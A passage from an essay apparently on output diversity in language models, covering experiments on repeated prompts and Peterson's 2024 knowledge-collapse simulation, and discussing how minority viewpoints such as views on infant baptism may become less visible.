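Asking for several answers at once, or for alternatives in follow-up questions, produced more names from every model. But the models kept naming the most famous people, and 22% of repeated requests produced no new valid name. Qwen 2.5 gave invalid names 71% of the time. These experiments concern names and proofs, not opinions, but they show that a user may learn little about a model's range from its usual answers.

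A user can also ask for a range of views with a bare prompt, without naming any community. Someone who asks which positions Christians hold on infant baptism will probably see v in the first answer, because the model can list several positions. The calculation above doesn't count such lists, since it assumes that each answer expresses one view. The better results for written percentages suggest that models may be good at this kind of description. Such lists can make a minority view much more visible, but they usually describe it in an outsider's words, so the description may not be faithful.

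Lists can leave out large groups too. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asked two small models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian, which has about 68 million speakers, 508 times. They mentioned a sign language once, although about 72 million people use one. The same models could presumably have listed sign languages for a user who thought to ask about them.

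### Whether people will look for rare views

Peterson's main argument is about what people do when answers are easier to get from a model than from other sources. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. In this sense, a book still in the library is lost if nobody thinks to open it.

His simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with wide tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn something and from which source:

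1. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, which stands for work such as reading a full book or searching an archive.
2. They can pay less for a draw from the centre of the curve only, which stands for an AI summary.
3. They can learn nothing in that round.

The 100 most recent draws form public knowledge. A person who pays for a draw earns more the closer it moves public knowledge to the truth. Everyone can see how much each source earned in earlier rounds and adjusts their expectations. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes current public knowledge as the full range of knowledge, so anything already missing becomes harder to find.

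Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI cost as much as the alternative, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. Based on the unrounded figures, a 20% discount left public knowledge about 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did. The default settings are severe, because the AI source covers little more than half of the distribution. When the source left out only the tails beyond two standard deviations, the effect was minimal.

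Unlike models, which train on whatever text their developers give them, people can choose their sources. If everyone relies on the cheap source, rare knowledge becomes scarce and therefore more valuable, so some people have a reason to pay for it. In the simulation, public knowledge stayed closer to the truth when people updated their expectations quickly. Without turnover between generations, the tails became thinner, but the loss didn't keep growing.

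This reply is reasonable for knowledge that produces visible results, such as a forgotten technique that turns out to work, but weaker for viewpoints. Peterson's simulated people can always see what the full-price source earned in earlier rounds, even if they didn't use it. Someone who asks a bare question about baptism and gets the usual answer has no comparable sign that another answer exists. People also aren't rewarded for finding a minority opinion, because there is no agreed truth to judge it against.

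The simulation has no communities either. Its tail is marginal, so it treats v like a view that a few people hold in every community. In reality, Baptists can learn what their own community believes without extra effort, and they have reasons to keep writing about it. That could preserve v among Baptists, and in prompts they write, even if few outsiders looked for it. This would help dissenters within the community much less, because their view doesn't appear reliably even when a prompt names the right group.
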